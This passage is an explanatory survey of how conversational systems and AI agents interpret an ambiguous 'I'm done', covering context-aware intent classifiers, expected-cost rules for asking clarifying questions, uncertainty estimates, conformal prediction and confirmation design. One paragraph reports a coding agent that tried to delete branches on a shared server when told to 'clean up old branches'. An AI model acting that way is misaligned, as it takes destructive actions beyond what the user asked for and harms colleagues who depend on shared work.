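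Of 806 messages labelled by hand, 69 asked for a change. Two people who labelled the same 224 messages agreed on 94.6% of them, but much of that agreement was easy because most messages plainly continued the lesson. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68, so some messages were evidently hard to label even for people who knew the lesson.

The researchers tested the classifiers on 162 messages. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of messages given a label that were labeled correctly) with *recall* (the share of messages that should have received the label and did). A conventional classifier based on word counts scored 0.62, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, at 0.77. But GPT-4o missed half the students who wanted to change. One version of GPT-3.5 found all of them, but four out of five messages it flagged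 as requests to change were not. The test set probably contained only about 14 such requests, so classifying a few messages differently would alter these figures considerably.

Cutler and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without context, so their results can't show how much context would have helped. The results do show a drawback of having few labels. The researchers labelled "I want to stop" as "change topic", and they planned to guide students with that label to another part of the tutor. That is a good response to "teach me mathematics" but a poor one to somebody who wants to stop using the tutor. Even a perfect classifier would have led to the same response, because the list had no label for leaving.

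### Measuring the difference context makes

Other researchers have trained similar classifiers with and without context and tested them on the same conversations. Gupta and colleagues used simulated conversations about restaurants and films. Three later comparisons used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between one person playing a customer and another playing a booking assistant. These are *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2020), *Improved Goal Oriented Dialogue via Utterance Generation and Look Ahead* (Ben-David, Carmeli and Anaby-Tavor, 2021), and the comparison by Ahmad and colleagues. Scores in the table are out of 100.

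| Comparison | Measure | Message alone | With context | Context supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Accuracy | 84.8 | 99.3 | The system's previous message |
| Ghosal and colleagues | F1 | 84.3 | 95.0 | All earlier messages |
| Ben-David and colleagues | Accuracy | 90.5 | 96.6 | The assistant's reply and the user's next message |
| Ahmad and colleagues | F1 | 89 | 92 | The system's previous message |

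The three oldest comparisons used technology that is now outdated, but like the newest, they show that context helps. It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to "I'm done."

Gupta and colleagues' classifier had only three intents to choose from, and the system's last message was nearly always enough to identify the right one. Giving a similar classifier a memory of up to 20 messages did not improve its recognition of intents further, but it slightly raised the share of messages interpreted without any error, including in details such as times and numbers. That share was 64.6% with no context, 84.2% with the previous message and about 87% with a longer memory. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a user who says "three" could mean a date, a time, a number of tickets or a restaurant's rating.

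Ghosal and colleagues note that the large gain they found from context is partly due to repetition. Someone looking for a hotel usually keeps looking for one over several messages, so a classifier can do well by repeating the label from the previous messages. This approach fails on messages like "I'm done", which may end whatever the person was doing. Context helped much less on a second set of conversations, in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. By one measure, a classifier without context did best at recognising how the potential donors responded.

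Ben-David and colleagues' figures overstate how much context helps, for a different reason. Their classifier used the user's next message, which a live system wouldn't have when it had to respond. With only the assistant's reply added, accuracy was 95.5%. But the assistant in MultiWOZ was a person who had already understood the request, so the reply could reveal the answer.

The same researchers also used conversations from a real customer-service chatbot, whose replies depended on a single-message classifier. The chatbot's reply did not improve accuracy, but the user's next message raised it by 4.5 percentage points. This makes sense if the chatbot often misunderstood users and they then corrected it. A system can therefore learn a good deal by waiting for the user's reaction, as long as its first response did nothing hard to undo.

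Ahmad and colleagues scored 14 intents separately and found that context helped with some far more than others. It made almost no difference to thanks and goodbyes, which classifiers recognised nearly perfectly from the words alone. But it raised the F1 score for requests for information about restaurants from 0.58 to 0.86, and about hotels from 0.63 to 0.82. A question like "What's the phone number?" could be about either, and the assistant's last message usually shows which. The modest overall gain, from 0.89 to 0.92, therefore understates how much context helps with messages that depend on it, as "I'm done" does.

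### Do large language models solve the problem?

A large language model can read a whole conversation, so it doesn't have the technical limitation of a classifier that sees only one message. *Beyond More Context* (2025), for example, uses such models to recognise intents over several turns. But the model still has to pick out the relevant earlier turns and draw the right conclusion from them.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests models by keeping a question's wording fixed and changing the situation around it. "Have you done your homework?" is a reprimand when a stern father asks it of a daughter who is playing games. When a panicked student asks her classmates, she is letting them know that she hasn't done hers. The model chooses from five interpretations. Each wrong one would fit the same question in a different situation, so nobody could pick the right one from the words alone.

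OpenAI's o3, the best of 12 models, agreed with the human consensus 67% of the time on 400 difficult items, compared with 88% for individual people. The models often read too much into a situation. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren picked items on which people or models had tended to disagree with the original answer, and stronger models have come out since, so the gap on ordinary messages is probably smaller.

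In the audio and video benchmark by Chen and colleagues, even the strongest model did far better with spoken requests than with their context. The three systems they analysed in depth recovered between 42% and 62% of the details that came from earlier conversation. GPT-5.4, which received transcripts and the assistant's earlier replies as text, recovered 59% of those details and 79% of the ones in the request itself. Errors in processing audio or video can't explain that gap, since the model received everything as text.

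Chen and colleagues then checked how much these failures matter to users. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer the same requests twice, once without help and once with a note saying what the user wanted, or that the user wanted nothing. People who compared the answers without knowing which was which called 40% of the pairs a tie. In 85.8% of the others, they preferred the answer written with the note. The model could often write a better answer when told the intent, so a good part of the problem was working out what the user wanted.

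### Which context is worth supplying

These studies point to a rough order of usefulness for the coaching course:

- **The system's last message.** It gave most of the benefit in Gupta and colleagues' test, and is cheap because the system wrote it.
- **Other recent messages from both sides.** When Ghosal and colleagues removed the other speaker's messages from everyday conversations, classifiers got noticeably worse at telling questions, statements and requests apart. Removing the speaker's own earlier messages did less harm.
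- **The user's reaction to the system's response.** This can reveal a misunderstanding, but it arrives too late to prevent a hasty action.
- **The state of the task and the user's longer history.** The invented table suggests that an earlier complaint could matter a great deal, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect.

Ghosal and colleagues add that context helps most with short replies like "yeah", "okay" and "no", which can mean quite different things. Context adds little to a long message such as "Please take me off the course, I've found a local group".

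One drawback of supplying context is the risk to privacy. Sending a full transcript to interpret two words could expose much more than the task requires. A coaching conversation, for example, may include details about a person's health, family or work that have nothing to do with whether they have finished an exercise. Ahmad and colleagues note that the most capable models mostly run on other companies' servers, and that providers often use customers' data for further training unless the customer has an enterprise licence.

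The system may not need the full text of earlier messages. Gupta and colleagues replaced the text of the system's previous message with a short code for its purpose, such as asking for a time. The classifier recognised intents just as well, with 99.5% accuracy against 99.3%. The coaching system could record "asked whether exercise 3 was finished" without storing any of the user's words. To take account of a complaint, it would have to store something about the user, but a note that the user had complained about reminders would reveal less than the message itself.

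Delay is another drawback, but it comes more from the size of the model than from the context. Ahmad and colleagues' small classifier processed over 7,000 messages in under a minute, even with the previous message attached. On the maths tutor, the word-count classifier took about a hundredth of a second per message, GPT-4o about a second, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, nearly five.

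*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports a roughly thousandfold difference in speed. The small classifier was also 11.8 points more accurate than the large model on a standard set of airline queries, and the two tied on a broader set of requests. Both sets consist of isolated requests, so the large model had no earlier conversation to use. An extra second matters little in a text-message course, but a voice assistant that someone has just told to stop has less time to respond.

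Stale or misleading information is the hardest problem to control when a classifier uses context. Ghosal and colleagues trained a classifier on conversations in their normal order, then shuffled the messages surrounding each one it had to label. Its F1 score on MultiWOZ fell from 96.1 to 67.9, below the 84.3 that a classifier reached with no context. A system that relies on context can therefore do worse than one that never had any, for instance if messages arrive late or out of order.

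*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests language models on a related problem, using 414 tasks in which the user revises an earlier decision, keeps it, or says something neutral. Models do better when the same requirements arrive in one message than when they have to work out which earlier ones still apply. Training the models with their own single-message answers as a guide raised accuracy by about 11 points on average.

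A model's earlier replies can also make its later ones worse. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports better results after replacing those earlier replies with neutral text. The gain was nearly the same when the replacement text was as long as the original, so a shorter conversation can't explain it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often respond about as well to a reduced history as to a full one, partly because many follow-up requests make sense on their own.

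The coaching system should still remember what it said, because "I'm done" is incomplete on its own and may be answering the system's question, "Finished exercise 3?" The findings support choosing context by relevance, as *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* suggests, more than they support dropping one side of the conversation.

A simple alternative is to keep a fixed number of recent turns, as in *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), where the classifier reads up to the last four. On the coaching course, that rule would discard a complaint about reminders after a few exchanges, even if the reminders were still arriving at six every morning. If the system kept the entire history instead, a complaint from week one would still count towards "leave course" in week five, even though the operator had moved the reminders to the evening and the person had been happy with them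 since. To tell these two people apart, the system needs a record of whether anyone fixed the problem.

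## When a system should ask before it acts

Even with good context, the meaning of "I'm done" will sometimes be unclear. The system can then keep the course going, end it, or send a *clarifying question*, which asks the user which meaning they intended. Asking every time would prevent most mistakes, but a person who reports a finished exercise every evening for twelve weeks would have to answer the same question 84 times. The system needs a rule for when uncertainty justifies a question.

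The standard rule comes from decision theory. The system estimates how likely each reading is, then picks the option with the best outcome on average. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this rule to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the chance was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment if it was high.

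### Three options and their costs

Suppose the coaching system only has to decide whether "I'm done" means "leave the course", and let *p* be the probability that it does. The invented penalties are 1 for asking a question, 50 for an unwanted exit (ending the course for someone who wanted to stay), and 20 for a missed exit (carrying on when someone wanted to leave). Only their ratios matter. The expected penalty is the average over many messages with the same *p*.

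| Option | Cost if the person wants to leave | Cost if the person wants to stay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the course going | 20 | 0 | 20*p* |
| End the course | 0 | 50 | 50(1 − *p*) |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking is better than carrying on when 20*p* is more than 1, which means *p* is above 5%. It is better than ending the course when 50(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below 98%. The system should therefore ask when *p* is between 5% and 98%. A system that couldn't ask would have to carry on when *p* is below about 71% and end the course when it is above that.

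In general, if a question costs *q*, a missed exit *M* and an unwanted exit *W*, asking is best when

*q*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *q*/*W*

The range shrinks as the penalty for asking a question increases. With these values of *M* and *W*, it disappears once the penalty exceeds about 14.

Horvitz's version has the same structure, but he assigns each outcome a benefit instead of a harm and lets these values change with the situation. Interrupting someone concentrating on other work does more harm, so the system should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the system should act on weaker evidence.

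### The rule on 100 messages

The table of 100 invented messages in the previous section gives a value of *p* for each situation: 1.7% after an exercise prompt, 8% in open chat and 47% after a complaint about reminders. A system that sees only the message has to use the overall 10%, which is above 5%, so it asks all 100 people. A system that also sees the context asks only the 40 people who wrote in open chat or after a complaint. It carries on without asking the 60 who wrote after an exercise prompt, so it misses the one who wanted to leave.

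| Strategy | Questions | Missed exits | Unwanted exits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask and never end the course | 0 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Use context, act on the likeliest reading | 0 | 3 | 8 | 460 |
| See only the message, ask when the rule favours it | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Use context, ask when the rule favours it | 40 | 1 | 0 | 60 |

Acting on the most likely reading is the most expensive strategy here, even though it makes the fewest labelling errors of any strategy that doesn't ask questions. Context saves money only by letting the system skip some questions, so it doesn't help a system that can't ask. The chance of leaving stays below 71% in all three situations, so such a system does best by never ending the course, which costs 200 with or without context.

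These totals assume that everyone answers the question correctly, that confusing "exercise complete" with "stop for tonight" does no harm, and that the operator knows the true percentages. The last assumption is doubtful after only 100 messages. One leaver among 60 people gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 9% for the true rate, so the operator can't be sure that the rate is below 5%. The estimate after a complaint is even rougher, at 25% to 70%, but that whole range lies between the two thresholds, so the system should ask in that case regardless of the exact figure.

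### When people don't answer, or answer wrongly

Suppose a fifth of the questions go unanswered, and the system then carries on with the course. Asking now costs 1 plus a fifth of the cost of carrying on, or 1 + 4*p*. The range in which asking is best narrows slightly, to between 6% and 91%. The message-only system still asks everyone, but two of the ten leavers don't reply, so its cost rises from 100 to 140. The cost for the system with context rises from 60 to 96. Both are still well below 200.

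If the system ended the course whenever nobody replied, asking would be much riskier. The message-only system would remove 18 people who wanted to stay, for a total penalty of 1,000. By the same rule, it would do better not to ask at all.

The calculation also assumes that people who want to leave are as likely to answer as everyone else. They may well be less likely, since they are tired of the texts and the question is another text. If five of the ten leavers ignored the question, the message-only system's total would be 200, with 100 from its questions and 100 from the missed exits, the same as if it had never asked. An operator should therefore not take silence to mean that someone is happy to continue.

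A wrong answer to a clarifying question does more damage than no answer. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember users' preferences, proves a rule for the case where both kinds of error are equally harmful. The assistant should ask only if its risk of being wrong without asking is greater than the burden of asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't show how often real answers are wrong.

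In the coaching example, one error does more harm than the other. If the system misreads one answer in 20 and acts on every answer, the lower threshold rises from 5% to about 16%, because most of the people it asks want to stay, and so most misread answers end somebody's course by mistake. The message-only system, at 10%, is then below the threshold and should stop asking. Asking is therefore more useful when people can answer with one unmistakable word than when the question invites another "I'm done".

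### What an answer is worth

The same rule can be stated in terms of the *value of information*, which is how much the expected cost falls if the system learns the answer before choosing. Here it equals the expected cost of the best option without asking, because a correct answer reduces the cost of error to zero. It is 0.33 after an exercise prompt, 1.6 in open chat and 9.3 after a complaint, so a question that costs 1 is worth asking in the last two cases. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956 and the decision theorist Ronald Howard in 1966.

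This is different from asking whenever the system is unsure. Consider two messages:

- The first has a 60% chance of meaning "exercise complete" and a 40% chance of meaning "stop for tonight". The system is very unsure, but since confusing the two costs nothing, the answer is worth nothing.
- The second has a 92% chance of meaning "exercise complete" and an 8% chance of meaning "leave the course". The system is fairly confident, but the answer is worth 1.6.

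A system that asked whenever its confidence fell below 80% would ask about the first message but not the second, when it should do the opposite.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the rule on language models. The model receives a list of things the user might want and assigns each one a probability. It then simulates the possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The tasks included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease from a patient's messages, worth 10. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition.

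A fixed confidence threshold is also hard to choose because the best value depends on the penalty for asking. In tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best threshold was 0.9 when the penalty was small and 0.5 when it was ten times larger. The rule lost only in the two conditions with the largest penalties. In the one with the largest, it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked scored 0, evidently because the model using the rule still overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found the model's probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals, so the rule relied on worse estimates in the task with the higher stakes.

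A system can also learn from what happens after it acts. If it sends the next exercise to someone who wanted to stop for the night, they can reply "no, tomorrow". Everyone has to answer if the system asks first, but only those it misunderstood have to correct it if it acts first. If a correction is twice as much trouble as a question, acting first causes less trouble on average whenever the system is right more than half the time.

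Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this into an assistant called REVOIR. It compares the value of asking with the value of acting and possibly being corrected. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions, first with the assistant's answer final and then with users able to correct it. When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell, while that total rose with every other method.

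In a second test, the assistant planned meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users in both tests, and real people may be less patient or less consistent.

More reasoning alone did not lead to better decisions about when to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked once the researchers set its reasoning effort above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had interpreted the request correctly.

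Corrections only help if the user notices the mistake in time. A user who wanted to stop for the night but gets exercise 4 will notice immediately, while one who has been silently removed from the course may not notice for weeks. The system therefore can't rely on the user to correct a mistaken removal.

### Where the probabilities come from

The rule needs an estimate of *p*. An operator with good records can simply count. If the system logs what came before each "I'm done" and what the person turned out to want, the estimate for each situation is a proportion, as in the table. Every answered question adds to those records. But the method needs many similar messages, and a general-purpose agent may never see the same request twice. Its developers usually have to get the estimate from the language model itself, in one of three ways:

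- **Stated confidence.** The model writes down how sure it is, for example "90%". This takes one request and works with any model.
- **Agreement among repeated samples.** The model answers the same message several times, and software groups the answers by meaning. If they differ, the system treats the model as unsure.
- **Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it might write next. If it gave low probabilities to the words it chose, it was less sure of them. Many commercial models don't reveal these figures.

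All three work less well when the user's message is ambiguous. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, made ambiguous versions of 539 clear questions by removing a key detail from each. They then tested how well 16 methods could detect a model's errors, counting it as an error if the model answered an ambiguous question instead of asking for the missing detail. They scored the methods on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the ambiguous questions lowered the result for stated confidence from 0.61 to 0.42, for the best method based purely on agreement from 0.58 to 0.43, and for a simple token-probability score from 0.58 to 0.44.

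Agreement between samples can be especially misleading with "I'm done". A model might label the message "exercise complete" ten times out of ten because that is the most common reading, which would make it appear completely certain. Agreement measures how consistently the model guesses, but whether to ask depends on how many readings are plausible. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that on ambiguous questions a simple probability score often did better than *semantic entropy*, a well-known measure of disagreement between samples.

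*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking directly at the possible readings of a request. When asked when the series *The Office* ended, the model lists what the question could mean, such as the British or the American version, instead of answering it. Software merges readings that differ only in wording and measures how widely the rest are spread. A second step can weight each reading by how likely it is.

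This method took much less computation than comparing answers but was only slightly more accurate. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, it gave the ambiguous one the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that used answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even a good score of this kind would not be enough for the expected-cost rule, which requires the probability of the one reading that would be harmful to get wrong.

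### Conformal prediction

Models' probabilities are often unreliable, so some researchers correct them with *conformal prediction*. This statistical method turns a model's scores into a short list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter has two bowls, one of them metal. The robot acts if its list has one option and asks if it has more.

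The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of *N* past cases for which the right option is known. KnowNo used 400.
2. For each case, record 1 minus the score that the model gave the right option. A high number means that the right option would have surprised the model.
3. Choose a target success rate, such as 85%. Sort the numbers from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*N* + 1) × 0.85, rounded up. This is the cutoff.
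4. For a new case, keep every option whose score is at least 1 minus the cutoff.
5. If one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person to choose.

The 100 "I'm done" messages can serve as a calibration set. Suppose a single-message classifier always gives "exercise complete" 0.70, "stop for tonight" 0.20 and "leave course" 0.10. Step 2 then produces 70 values of 0.30, 20 of 0.80 and 10 of 0.90. With a target of 85%, the position is 101 × 0.85 = 85.85, rounded up to 86. The 86th value is 0.80, so the system keeps every option that scores at least 0.20 and asks everyone whether they have finished the exercise or want to stop for tonight.

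The right option is on that list for 90 of the 100 people, which is well above the target. But the other ten are the people who want to leave, and the question doesn't offer them that choice. Raising the target to 90% raises the cutoff to 0.90, which keeps all three options on the list.

The guarantee holds however bad the model's scores are. Poor scores make the lists longer, so the system asks more often. But the guarantee depends on several conditions:

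- **New cases must resemble the calibration cases.** More precisely, both must be independent draws from the same distribution. If the operator moves the reminders to six in the morning, more people will want to leave, and the old cutoff may no longer be right.
- **People must answer accurately.** The guarantee covers the list, and only a correct choice from the list turns it into a correct action.
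- **The target is an average.** As the example shows, the errors can all fall on one group, and the method takes no account of how much each error costs.

An unlucky calibration set could also produce a bad cutoff, so Ren and colleagues tighten it until the target holds with 99% probability over the choice of calibration cases. Tasks with several steps need another adjustment, because each action changes the situations the robot meets later. For these tasks, they calibrate on whole sequences and give each sequence the score of its weakest step. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives.

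Later tests were less encouraging. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, one clear ("pour it into a ceramic mug") and one ambiguous ("pour it into a mug", with two mugs in the room). A good robot should ask about preferences like this one, but not about things most people take for granted, such as whether to wash vegetables for a salad. The researchers tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on four language models.

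The robots mostly either always asked or never asked, and their lists were usually about as long for clear tasks as for ambiguous ones. A much simpler method, in which the model names one action and labels it "certain" or "uncertain", more often included the action the user wanted. On KnowNo's original tasks, the researchers got results similar to the published ones, so the harder tasks probably explain most of the difference. The four models are now well out of date, the newest being GPT-4 and Llama 3. But the results fit the theory, since conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often a system is wrong, and a robot can meet that guarantee by asking about everything. Whether its questions are useful depends on the quality of the scores.

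### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A single confidence score combines two kinds of uncertainty that call for different responses. When someone tells a shopping agent to "find me a shirt", it may be unclear which size they want, and the agent should ask because only the user can answer that. If the user specified everything but the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, it may be unclear which one fits the description, and the agent should keep looking.

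The same distinction applies to the coaching course. When someone says "I'm done", the system may know how to carry out every possible action, but it doesn't know which one the person wants. When someone says "Please take me off the course", it knows what they want, but two accounts might share the phone number. Asking "Do you want to leave?" would be pointless and annoying. The system should check its records and, if it still has to ask, ask which account to close.

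In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report its doubt about the request separately from its doubt about the action. Before choosing each action, the agent rates the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and it must ask if the rating is 0.5 or more. It also states how confident it is in the action. Matsnev tested this method with five language models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail the agent needed, and compared it with two kinds of agent that give a single confidence score at each step. On the household tasks, the method's average F1 score for asking when a detail was missing was 73% higher than that of agents that didn't keep their earlier scores, and 36% higher than that of agents that did.

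The absolute scores were modest, however. The average F1 score was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. Half the tasks lacked a detail, so an agent that asked every time would have scored 0.67, although half its questions would have been pointless. F1 penalises such questions only lightly, but the comparison still shows that the agents were far from knowing when to ask. GPT-5.1 noticed only about one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests.

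When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%. Rating the request also seemed to interfere slightly with the agents' work on the task. Their success rate averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method, although a gap that small could partly be chance.

Separating the two kinds of doubt gives the expected-cost rule a better input, because asking the user can reduce only the doubt about the request. The rule is still needed, because a request can be very incomplete even when no misreading of it would do much harm.

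### Who sets the costs?

Everything so far depends on the figures 1, 20 and 50, which somebody has to choose. LookOut had default values, but users could change them or set the thresholds for asking and acting directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who picks a threshold is implicitly judging how bad each outcome would be. A developer who tells an agent to ask whenever it is less than 80% sure has also made that judgment, probably without noticing, and has applied it equally to marking an exercise complete and ending a course.

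The burden a question places on the user is hard to estimate because it varies. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, but the tenth in a week is surely more irritating than the first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that handles several tasks for one person. Each question uses attention that another task might need more, so the agent may do better to search for the missing information itself, or to work on something else while it waits for an answer. A text is also more disruptive at eleven at night than at six in the evening.

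The operator and the user can also disagree about how harmful each mistake is. An unwanted exit hurts both, since the user loses the course and the operator loses a customer. A missed exit mainly hurts the user, and the operator may gain another monthly payment. Suppose the operator rates the harm of a missed exit at 2 instead of 20. The lower threshold then rises from 5% to 50%. The chance of leaving after a complaint is 47%, so the system never asks anyone. The ten missed exits total 200 by the users' figures but only 20 by the operator's, which is less than the total for any strategy that involves questions. The system would be following the rule perfectly, and its reports would show an efficient service with few departures.

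When a decision belongs to the user, such as whether to stay on a course, it seems right for the rule to weigh the harm or annoyance to the user. An operator can't measure these exactly, but it can ask people who left how long they had wanted to leave, and people who stayed whether the questions bothered them. Other cases involve people who aren't in the conversation. If a coding agent stops the test server after "I'm done", the user may lose nothing while two colleagues lose their work. The rule will protect those colleagues only if someone has included harm to them in it.

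### Fixed rules for irreversible actions

One response to these difficulties is to require the system to ask before the most serious actions every time, however sure it is of the user's meaning. For ending the course, this would remove the upper threshold of 98%, but the system would still use the lower threshold to decide whether to ask or carry on.

The fixed rule adds little loss. When the chance of leaving is actually 99%, ending the course without asking has an expected loss of 0.5 and asking has a loss of 1, so the rule adds 0.5. It can never add more than 1 per message, the loss from asking the question. But if the model reports 99% when the true figure is 90%, ending the course has an expected loss of 5, and the rule saves 4. Errors of this kind are common. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's stated confidence was higher than its actual success rate on all five sets of tasks, whichever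 method it used.

Rare disasters make the case stronger. The table of 100 messages leaves out people who write "I'm done" in despair. Suppose we assign a harm of 5,000 to overlooking one of them. If one message in 1,000 comes from someone in that state, the expected harm of ignoring the possibility is 5 and the system should always check. If it is one in 10,000, the expected harm is 0.5 and it shouldn't. A few hundred messages are too few for any operator to distinguish those two rates, and many people would object to putting a number on the harm at all. A fixed rule, such as having a human look at any message that could express distress, doesn't depend on either estimate.

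Fixed rules that require confirmation get in the way when a request is already clear. Someone who writes "Take me off the course, please" has made a decision, and a compulsory "Are you sure?" makes it harder to carry out. An operator that profits when people fail to leave has an incentive to add such a question and call it a safeguard. The fixed rule should therefore apply only to ambiguous messages, though the system must still use some judgment to decide which messages are explicit.

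Making the action less final is better, when possible. One of Horvitz's principles is to do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. The coaching system could similarly stop all texts but keep the person's place, so that one reply would restart the course. If the harm from an unwanted pause is rated 5 instead of 50, the range in which the system should ask shrinks to between 5% and 80%.

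After a complaint, pausing is also a better fallback than carrying on if the person doesn't answer. If a fifth of the people asked don't reply, asking and then carrying on has an average loss of about 2.9 per message, compared with about 1.5 for asking and then pausing. In open chat, where few people want to leave, carrying on still has a slightly lower loss.

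## Ways to settle the meaning

Pausing the course is one way to respond to "I'm done" without knowing exactly what the person wants. The table lists six methods, starting with those that require the least from the user.

| Method | Possible response to "I'm done" | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the context | "Well done. Here's exercise 4." | Nothing |
| Take the narrowest reading and offer a wider one | "Stopped for tonight. To leave the course, reply LEAVE." | Reply only if the reading is wrong |
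| Act, but allow time to undo it | "I've stopped your texts. Reply BACK by Sunday to keep your place." | Reply only if the reading is wrong |
| Ask which reading the user meant | "End today's session, or leave the course?" | Choose |
| Ask for confirmation and name the consequence | "This cancels your remaining seven weeks. Leave the course?" | Approve or refuse |
| Require a deliberate step | "To erase your course history, reply with the name of the course." | Type the name |

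A system can combine these methods. It might check the context first, act if that makes the meaning clear, and ask the user only if the message is still unclear.

### Settling it without a question

If the system asked "Finished exercise 3?" two minutes ago and its records show the exercise as open, it can take "I'm done" to refer to that exercise, mark it complete and send the next one. Google's *Learn about conversation*, a guide for designers of voice apps, recommends using earlier messages this way because a conversation usually stays on its subject until the user changes it.

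The same guide says that "I'm done" usually means the person has got what they came for and is saying goodbye. That is a fair guess for an app that sells flowers, but it would be wrong for 70 of the 100 invented messages from the coaching course, because those senders had only finished an exercise.

An agent can also check what its action would affect. Before a coding agent shuts down the test server, it can look up who is connected. If two colleagues are connected, the agent has good reason to leave the server running or ask first, whatever the user meant by "I'm done."

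Lookups require no effort from the user, but they fail when the records are wrong, a message arrives late, or the context leaves the meaning open, as it does after a complaint about reminders.

The system can then take the narrowest reading that makes sense and say so, as in "Stopped for tonight. To leave the course, reply LEAVE." The user can still leave by sending one more word, or ask for another exercise. At 54 characters, this message fits the limit Google set for apps on its voice assistant, which allowed an app one last reply of at most 60 characters after a user said "stop" or "cancel".

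Designers call this *implicit confirmation*, because the system states what it understood and moves on without waiting for an answer. The speech software company Nuance warns in *Requesting confirmation* that users may not notice an error, or may feel unsure how to correct it. Nuance therefore recommends the method only when the system is confident and a mistake would do little harm. On the coaching course the system often isn't confident, so it should choose an action that would do little harm if wrong.

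The system also has to handle corrections. Google's *Confirmations* tells designers to expect people to say "no" and give the right version straight away, as in "No, 7 AM". One of its examples of bad design is an app that mistakes a correction for a "no" to "Will that be all?" The coaching system could make the same mistake if it ended its message with "Anything else?" and someone replied "No, I want to leave the course."

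Narrow readings also suit agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It could have deleted the local copies first, then offered to delete the ones on the server.

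If a person wants to leave the course, however, stopping only for the night keeps them enrolled. The texts start again the next day if they overlook the offer at the end of the message.

The third method is to act on a wider reading but leave time to undo the action. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, praises the way Gmail handles a discarded reply. Gmail removes the draft at once and displays a line of text with an option to restore it. Most people can carry on without answering a confirmation prompt, and those who clicked the wrong button lose nothing. Raskin's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* makes this a general rule for cases where users could lose work. People form habits, so some will always discard the wrong thing, and software should let them get it back.

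On the coaching course, the equivalent is to pause the course and remove the person if they don't reply within a few days. The operator must make sure that replying BACK still works. If the system passes "I'm done" to the phone provider as a formal opt-out, the provider may block the number, and the reply would do nothing.

An undo also doesn't help when the effect is beyond the system's control. Google advises designers to confirm the exact wording before sending a message to someone else, because the user can't correct it afterwards. Similarly, restarting the test server won't bring back any work the colleagues hadn't saved.

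### "Are you sure?" and "Which did you mean?"

A confirmation, unlike a clarifying question, offers the user only the reading the system has already chosen. Suppose the coaching system has interpreted "I'm done" as "leave the course". The table compares the results of two questions it could ask, depending on what the person wants.

| What the person wants | Likely answer to "Are you sure?" | Result | Likely answer to "End today's session, or leave the course?" | Result |
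|---|---|---|---|---|
| To report a finished exercise | "Yes" | Removed from the course | "Neither, I've finished the exercise" | The course continues |
| To stop for tonight | "Yes" | Removed from the course | "Today's session" | The texts stop until tomorrow |
| To leave the course | "Yes" | Removed from the course | "Leave the course" | Removed from the course |

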